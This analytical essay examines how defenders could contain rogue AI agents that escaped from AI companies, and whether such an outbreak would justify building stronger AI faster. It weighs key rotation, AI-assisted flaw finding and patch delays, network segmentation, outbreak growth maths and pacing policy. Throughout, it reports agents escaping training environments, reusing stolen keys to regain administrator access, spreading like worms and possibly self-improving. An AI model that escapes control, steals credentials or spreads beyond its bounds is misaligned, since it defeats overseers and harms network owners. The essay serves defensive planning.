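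It does suggest that counting running copies may not be enough. The agents that gained access inside OpenAI on July 19 included some running on a different model. They regained administrator access using key material that agents from the earlier attack had left in storage, so no agent had to keep running in between. In an outbreak, defenders who shut down every copy they could find but left the stolen keys valid might make it easier for the next copy to regain access.

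## Finding and fixing the flaws agents spread through

Replacing stolen keys stops an agent from reusing them, but the agent may still get in through a software flaw. Defenders can use weaker AI for tasks such as reading a log or switching off a server, because their job is easier than the agents'. They lack this advantage when searching for flaws, because both sides examine the same code for the same mistakes. If an agent finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, there is no patch to install, so the surest protection is for defenders to have found and fixed it first. The case for defenders using frontier models is therefore strongest in the search for flaws.

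Defenders with the best models have a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap widens after each open release until the next one, which is why the estimate for October was longer, at eight months. A defender who searches with a frontier model now may therefore find flaws months before rogue agents could, but this helps only if the fixes reach people's machines in time.

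### From discovery to installation

After someone finds a suspected flaw, a reviewer has to check that it is real and judge how serious it is. The finder then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. They write, test and release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a flaw of high or critical severity at two weeks. Installing the patch takes much longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) uses February data and reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others. Writing and installing a patch therefore takes roughly 100 to 120 days, which would use up nearly all of a four-month head start. Half of installations take longer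 than the median, and the total leaves out the time a finding waits for review.

The rules on secrecy allow less time than patches usually take to install. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers currently have 90 days before the company publishes a flaw. For flaws reported from January 2027, they will have 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it is not. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. On Moody's figures, most of the affected systems would still be unpatched when those details are published.

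Attackers can move much faster. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that attackers had used 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) put the median time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use in an attack at 272 days. Heaton used the date on which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed each flaw as exploited, which may be long after the first attack, and this may explain part of the difference between the two figures. Almost half of the flaws in Heaton's analysis took more than a year to reach the list, so old flaws remain useful to attackers.

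Rogue agents could use published flaws too. The Toronto worm read public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks rely on known flaws, unpatched systems and configuration mistakes. Defenders don't need a frontier model to find a flaw that is already in a public database.

### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the better model made a large difference, although the two versions differed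 and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which gave these figures for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
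| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those reported to them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Some confirmed flaws remain unreported.

The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which it knows of a released patch. None of the three is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service, and Anthropic sells the model. But even by Anthropic's count, most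 of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

Neither figure includes flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, such as those in Firefox. Companies that control their own code can act faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, publicly available model. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the November dashboard. The two groups of flaws may have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that how fast a flaw is fixed depends more on who owns the code than on which model finds it.

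VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be, but the number would also be low if finding the flaws early had let defenders fix them before anyone exploited them.

### A surge of reports and a shortage of people

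Those 442 flaws were about 0.5% of the 93,450 catalogued in 2026 by early November. The total soon passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Since so few of these flaws are credited to Anthropic, the increase does not seem to depend on one restricted model.

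Wrong reports take up maintainers' time, as correct ones do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms checked and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Curl is also unusually well tested, so its obvious flaws have probably already been fixed.

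Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* calls maintainers' attention the scarcest resource in the process, and its auditors try to report only serious flaws. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching (TNW, 2026). The credits may help maintainers draft fixes, but under Anthropic's scanning programme a person still has to approve every patch.

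Large companies can produce patches faster, but this leaves their customers with a backlog of patches to install. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. An organisation that runs Microsoft's software then has to test the updates and find a time to install them.

Skipping the tests is also risky. Several large technology outages occurred between November 11 and 17. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. An outage of a few hours may be worth accepting to stop an outbreak, but a hospital or an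 air traffic control centre cannot assume that it is.

Organisations don't have to treat every patch as urgent. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), an analysis by Microsoft, which sells security products, found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. It advises defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed they are and how much damage could follow. This advice may be less reliable against rogue agents. Human attackers concentrate on a few flaws partly because each attack takes work, but an agent running on stolen computing power can try unusual flaws at almost no extra cost.

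### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that smaller models can largely find the flaws that Mythos found. If he is right, defenders would not need access to frontier models for this work. Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding and fixing flaws.

Fort gave eight small and open-weight models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. One, in the FreeBSD operating system, was a function that copied data from the network into a space too small to hold it. The other, in OpenBSD, was subtler and depended on very large numbers wrapping around, so that two contradictory comparisons could both be true. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested whether models could recognise that the repaired FreeBSD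 code was safe. The table shows the six models that completed all the runs.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Explained the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly |
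| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |

The models reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. A tool with that error rate would be useless by itself on a large program, because false alarms would far outnumber real flaws, as in the account-screening example. Fort responds that the surrounding system has to filter out such errors.

Critics also objected that Fort had made the search too easy. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider whether numbers could wrap around. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, but says a good system would narrow the search in much the same way.

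*Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software. Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and eight attempts each to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, none of the models found either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function.

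Another security company got nearly the opposite result. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 a file. The same two models failed in one company's test and succeeded in the other's, so the instructions and software around a model must matter a great deal.

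AISLE then built a simple pipeline that feeds every file to a very small model and uses further calls to check the answers. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports results with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range. The pipeline rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not claim the same for OpenBSD. An independent researcher, clearbluejar, repeated the test with open-weight models on a local machine. The pipeline at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw when it used the default settings and had a whole subsystem to search.

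Results on other software are mixed too. Fort wrote in a comment on the penetration tester's review that AISLE's full system found six more flaws in curl after Mythos had found one low-severity flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one type of web flaw, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. That ranking is weak evidence about the model itself, because Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the other models and ran it in a product designed to look for many types of flaw.

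Mythos has a clearer advantage in turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, a test Anthropic helped fund or otherwise support, it achieved a full takeover with 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. This skill helps defenders because a working attack proves a flaw is real, which could save maintainers from investigating false reports.

Small models can partly make up for their lower ability by running many times. A model with a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 100 independent runs. Repetition does not help with flaws the model cannot understand, and each run adds false alarms. A large population of agents could use the same method, and false alarms would matter less to them because a failed attack does them little harm.

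On this evidence, smaller models can do much of the routine searching, while frontier models are better at finding subtle flaws and proving that a flaw is real. If the agents run on smaller models, the flaws that only a frontier model can find are the least urgent, because the agents probably cannot find them yet. Defenders then need models about as capable as the agents' own to find the flaws agents can use now, and frontier models to find those they may use in a few months. If the agents run on a frontier model, defenders already need frontier access to find the flaws agents can use now.

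### Devices without patches and flaws without names

Some machines will never receive a fix. The maker of a cheap television box may have stopped issuing updates, and its owner may not know that it needs any. Finding another flaw in such a device does little to secure it. The useful measures are replacing it, disconnecting it or blocking the route to it, as IPIDEA did against Kimwolf.

Isolation also works against flaws that nobody has discovered. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, so that an intruder on one machine can reach only a few others, and checking identity and permission for every request. They also advise installing less software on each machine, which leaves less to attack. Dividing their 33-machine test network into three separate groups of 11 would have limited an agent on one machine to reaching 10 others directly, instead of 32.

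To cross into another group, the agent would need a permitted connection, a stolen password or a flaw in the equipment that separates them. That equipment therefore deserves the most careful search for flaws, and a frontier model may be worth its cost there. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a service that was supposed to limit their access. But dividing up a network mostly requires knowing which machines need to communicate, and someone has to deal with the complaints when a necessary connection stops working.

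Guan and colleagues also propose adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. An organisation could run it on its own network to attack each machine as a rogue agent might, then fix the weakness that let it in. Unlike Welchia, it would have the owner's permission, and administrators could give it access, so it would not need to spread by itself.

The proposal requires a model no more capable than the agents' own, because a defender could run the tool on the same open-weight model that the agents were likely to use. But the defender would have to repeat the search even after a successful one, because the worm took different routes in different runs and many of its attacks failed. Repeating it would be especially important after the network changed or a better open-weight model came out.

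Fixing flaws is less certain to work than finding them, because Guan and colleagues tested only the attacks. Changing a weak password is simple, but a program that rewrites a server's configuration could interrupt the service it is meant to protect. Guan and colleagues call for automatic ways to verify that a patch works, and for forecasts of when patches will arrive, so that operators can decide whether to wait or disconnect a machine. The worm's slow spread would give operators some time to decide, though faster models would leave them less.

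### Which steps a stronger model would speed up

| Step | Main cause of delay | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | Some require great skill to notice | Yes, especially with subtle flaws |
| Checking reports | Too few expert reviewers | Yes, if it raises fewer false alarms and can prove its findings |
| Writing patches | Maintainers' time | Partly, by drafting and testing fixes that people then approve |
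| Installing patches | Testing, interruptions and neglect | Slightly, by testing for side effects |
| Protecting devices without patches | Cost of replacing or isolating them | Hardly at all |

A model that only finds flaws faster will lengthen the queue for the other steps. If a better model halved the time it takes to write a patch, from two weeks to one, it would save seven of the roughly 100 days between a report and a typical installation. Halving the median time to install patches for exploited flaws would save more than 43 days, and an organisation could do much of that by switching on automatic updates or agreeing in advance when its servers may restart.

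## Whether an outbreak would justify building stronger AI faster

Even if a stronger model would help defenders, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry to build one. An outbreak would justify the hurry only if four conditions held:

1. What holds the defence back is a lack of capability, rather than a lack of authority, access or staff.
2. The best existing models are not enough, even when defenders make full use of them.
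3. The new model arrives in time to change the outcome.
4. The new model does not strengthen rogue agents as much as it strengthens defenders.

### If defenders had a perfect analyst

Suppose it takes an average of 20 days to clean an infected machine, with two days spent working out what is wrong and 18 spent reaching the owner and getting the machine cleaned. An analyst who could instantly and correctly answer any question about an agent would cut the total to 18 days, which would raise the removal rate from 5% to about 5.6% a day. If the analysis took 18 days and everything else took two, the same analyst would raise the rate to 50% a day.

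The analyst would help most with agents that are hard to recognise, and least with neglected household devices, where owners and internet providers cause most of the delay.

Most of what participants asked for in one crisis exercise would not come from a better AI model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which 50 people played the US president's national security advisers. About a third were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

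The players found that their best options ruled one another out. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case China moved against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

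Whether an outbreak would justify speeding up AI development depends on where the agents came from. Doing so might look sensible if a foreign government had attacked with a better model. But if the agents had escaped from an American company's tests, rushing that company into training a stronger model could lead to a second escape. The agents' origin may also become harder to establish. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in the Defense One article *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that investigators identify attackers partly by their tactics. If attackers all use the same agents, their tactics will no longer help to identify them.

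In the second half of the exercise, the players learned that uncontrolled agents were spreading worldwide. They asked for backups for infrastructure, a private channel to Beijing and ways to shut down particular systems. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, which they thought might require help from AI companies. In every run, some players argued that countering AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and wanted plans for developing and deploying those defences rapidly.

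That request was the closest the exercise came to the claim that an outbreak would justify building stronger AI faster, although specialised tools built on existing models might also have satisfied those players. The organisers had decided in advance that the agents would spread almost everywhere, so the exercise is evidence of what such people would ask for, but not of what would work.

### Making full use of existing models

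Before anyone trains a new model, defenders can get more out of existing ones at lower cost. The quickest way is to let more defenders use them. Safety filters kept Hugging Face from using frontier models to investigate the July attack. An AI company could avoid this by checking defenders' identities in advance, relaxing the filters for their accounts and recording what they do. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, but an outbreak could involve thousands of hosting firms and internet providers, most of which have never dealt with an AI company's security team.

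Governments can also cut off access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A similar order during an outbreak would shut out defenders in every other country, while rogue agents could still cross borders. Training a stronger model would not help those defenders, because the government would probably restrict that model too.

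Verified access carries its own risk, because an agent that stole a defender's account would have a frontier model with relaxed filters. The company could reduce this risk by accepting requests only from registered machines and limiting how much each account can use. A new model would need the same precautions, so the risk is not a reason to prefer building one.

Defenders could also give existing models more computing power. If a model has a 30% chance of recognising a hidden agent each time it reads a log, and its errors are independent, eight readings give it a 94% chance of recognising the agent at least once. Errors by the same model are not fully independent, so some of the readings should come from other models. Chips used for a hurried 90-day training run would be unavailable for this work.

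The third alternative is to adapt an existing model to one defensive job. A company could train a detector on the logs and network traffic of captured agents without making it better at planning or persuasion. If rogue agents stole the detector, they could learn how to evade it, but they would not gain much general ability. But a stolen tool for finding software flaws would be as useful to the agents as to the defenders.

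These measures could still fail if agents running on the best existing model hid in ways that no existing model could recognise. Each reading would then have almost no chance of success, and more readings would not help. But defenders would have to try the existing models at scale to find out. They could start on the first day of an outbreak, whereas a new model would take months.

### Thirty doublings in 90 days

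Suppose a company could train, test and deploy a stronger model within 90 days in an emergency. The table shows how much an outbreak would grow in 90 and 180 days if nothing slowed it. The last column gives the share of copies defenders would have to remove each day to stop the growth.

| Doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 180 days | Daily removal that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 1 billion times | About 1 billion billion times | 21% |
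| 10 days | 512 times | About 262,000 times | 6.7% |
| 30 days | 8 times | 64 times | 2.3% |
| 90 days | 2 times | 4 times | 0.8% |

No real outbreak could grow a billionfold, as doubling every three days for 90 days would imply. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become two million in 33 days, about as many as the devices Kimwolf infected. Well before day 90, either defenders would have contained the outbreak or the agents would have run out of machines they could use. A new model might help with the clean-up, but it would arrive too late to prevent the spread.

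If copies doubled every 30 days, the population would be only eight times as large when the model arrived, and a better defence could still make a large difference. But slow growth makes the new model less necessary, since defenders could stop the outbreak from growing by removing 2.3% of the copies a day.

The same tension exists when defenders have already slowed a fast outbreak. If copies would otherwise double every three days, removing about 19% of them a day stretches the doubling time to 30 days, and removing 21% stops the growth. Defenders who already remove 19% a day need only a small improvement, and better coordination or more staff would probably provide it sooner than a new model. The main exception is a slow outbreak of copies that existing tools cannot detect, because defenders could not find enough copies to remove even 2.3% a day.

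The benefit of acceleration also depends on how much time it saves. If the number of rogue agents doubled every 30 days, an emergency programme that cut the company's development time from 180 days to 90 would leave defenders facing a population that had grown eightfold instead of 64-fold. If the model was due in 100 days anyway, finishing it in 90 would make the population only about a fifth smaller.

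Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a slow outbreak with a 30-day doubling time had begun in November, cancelling the delay would have meant facing about 38% as many copies when the model was ready as with the delay. Losing this benefit is a real drawback of deliberately slowing development, but it would matter only if the new model could do something against the outbreak that existing models could not.

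### A fixed model falls behind anyway

Rogue agents that keep using the same model fall further behind the frontier even without an emergency programme to build stronger AI. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, defined by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the frontier horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Agents that began eight months behind and never changed their model would be 20 months behind after a year, and the frontier model could then handle tasks about 47 times as long as theirs could.

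This calculation depends on the doubling time, not on any model's exact horizon, and the doubling time is the more robust estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while some errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were 10% longer, the frontier horizon would still grow about eightfold in a year.

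It is less clear what an eightfold or tenfold increase means for defenders. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Most of this unevenness is among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Current models can handle much longer tasks, so a further tenfold increase should be a substantial step, at least on tasks like METR's.

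Much defensive work is messier than those tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world time horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's horizon was growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Models also did worse on METR's new tests of judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

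If Naam is right, a newer model will give defenders less of an advantage than we would expect from the tenfold figure, and agents on a fixed model will still fall behind, but more slowly. This also weakens the case for acceleration, because a rushed model would improve practical work just as little.

Rogue agents that switched to each new open-weight model would stay roughly eight months behind defenders who kept updating their own models on the normal schedule.

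### Who else would get the stronger model

Rogue agents can get a stronger model through stolen weights, stolen accounts or developers who copy its methods. Even without theft, open-weight models tend to catch up within months. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, expects a model as capable as the one behind the Hugging Face attack to become widely available without guardrails, according to Defense One.

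Suppose acceleration brings the next frontier model forward by three months, and open-weight developers still take eight months to match it. Defenders and rogue agents would then both get a better model three months earlier than otherwise. Defenders would benefit overall only if they used their eight-month lead to make lasting changes, such as fixing flaws. A fix typically takes more than 100 days to reach people's machines, so many of the benefits could arrive late in those eight months. If agents stole the weights on the first day, defenders would have no lead, although the agents would still need enough hardware to run the model.

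The new model could also be the source of the next outbreak. Keeping it from the public would not prevent this, since most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from one of its training environments in September. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company racing to stop an outbreak would be under more pressure to ignore such warnings and might find a pause harder to justify.

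A simple inequality shows how much this risk matters. Let *b* be the chance that having the new model early saves a defence that would otherwise fail, and *H* the harm from the present outbreak. Let *q* be the added chance that the hurried programme causes a second outbreak, and *K* the harm from that one. Hurrying reduces the expected harm only if

*b* × *H* > *q* × *K*.

If *b* is 10% and an outbreak of the stronger model would do ten times as much harm as the present one, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a second outbreak by less than one percentage point (*q* < 1%). Nobody can measure these quantities well, but after two escapes at one company in three months, it would be hard to show that *q* is that small.

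### When speeding up might be right

The case for acceleration is strongest when the agents improve themselves. Waiting would then allow *r* to rise, and the agents would ignore any safety rules that slowed the companies down. Recent evidence makes such self-improvement more plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the view that AI is now speeding up AI research considerably, although Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

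But research takes computing power as well as intelligence, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments, so the two matter equally.

Suppose rogue agents had the 10,000 chips imagined earlier and a company used a site like Colossus 2, with about 70 times the power. If the agents somehow matched the company's research labour, they would improve their algorithms about 12% as fast as the company. But their labour would also have to run on their own 10,000 chips, so they would have about one-seventieth of the company's labour and computing power, and would progress about 1.4% as fast.

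The agents could do better if AI can keep improving itself without additional computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this somewhat more likely than before, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. He still thinks such a shortage could appear later, and that some improvements may emerge only when developers train at a larger scale, which agents with a fixed supply of chips could not do. If self-improvement works on a fixed supply, it should work for the companies too, so the agents would gain on the companies only if the agents made an unusual discovery or the companies had agreed to hold back. If the companies had agreed to hold back, defenders might need to relax a limit temporarily, which is a smaller step than starting an emergency programme.

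Another difficult case is the escape of a rival state's model that is stronger than anything the defenders have. That model counts towards *f*, so strictly speaking this is a problem of access. The rival government could share the model, reveal its weaknesses or help shut down the servers it runs on. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a channel to China for this kind of emergency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, praised White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

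A government might refuse to admit that its model had escaped, and defenders could then get an equivalent only by building it. If they were six months behind and could double their pace, they would catch up in about three months. A population of rogue agents doubling every 30 days would grow eightfold in that time, compared with 64-fold in six months. This is the most convincing case for acceleration, provided that the defenders' existing models have failed and the evidence about the source is good. A government that wrongly blamed a rival would start a race for no good reason and might lose the cooperation it needed.

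In the last case, nobody can eradicate the rogue agents, and defenders have to suppress them for years. A new model would certainly arrive in time, but even without rushing, the frontier's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years at METR's estimated rate. Defenders would need a budget for replacing their models regularly, as well as agreements that give them access to each new one. Finishing one of those models three months early would make little difference to the outcome, and every rushed project would risk another escape.

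### Positions since the July attack

The best-known proposals from the AI industry since July have been for slowing down. More than 1,100 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that month, according to Constantin. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate halt. Clark welcomed the statement in the same newsletter issue where he suggested releasing defensive agents as white blood cells. The two positions are compatible, because defenders can deploy large numbers of existing agents without anyone building stronger ones sooner.

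Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI, but he says his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and allow control over the pace of frontier development. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

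His proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During an outbreak, a 90-day wait could delay the next model by as long as the emergency programme imagined above would last. But the limit applies to using a model for AI development, so the company could still give the finished model to defenders immediately.

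Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to benefit itself. His objection is about who would gain from the rules, and it could be right even if a slower pace made outbreaks less likely. It is also somewhat relevant to defence, because rules that drove out smaller developers would leave defenders with fewer independent models to check one another's work.

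Calls for a faster defensive build-up, such as the NCSC's plan for a Cyber Shield, mostly concern using AI. CFR also mentions a report that Anthropic placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations with AI. A government can do all of this with models that companies already have.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit or who would enforce it.

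They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Such a limit would still let defenders run existing models on more chips, or train a narrow detector that predicts text no better than the model it came from. But it would rule out a stronger general model until the safeguards were ready, even if a rogue agent or a rival state's model had already passed the limit. An agreement would need a rule for that situation, including who decides that the evidence is good enough and how the exception ends.
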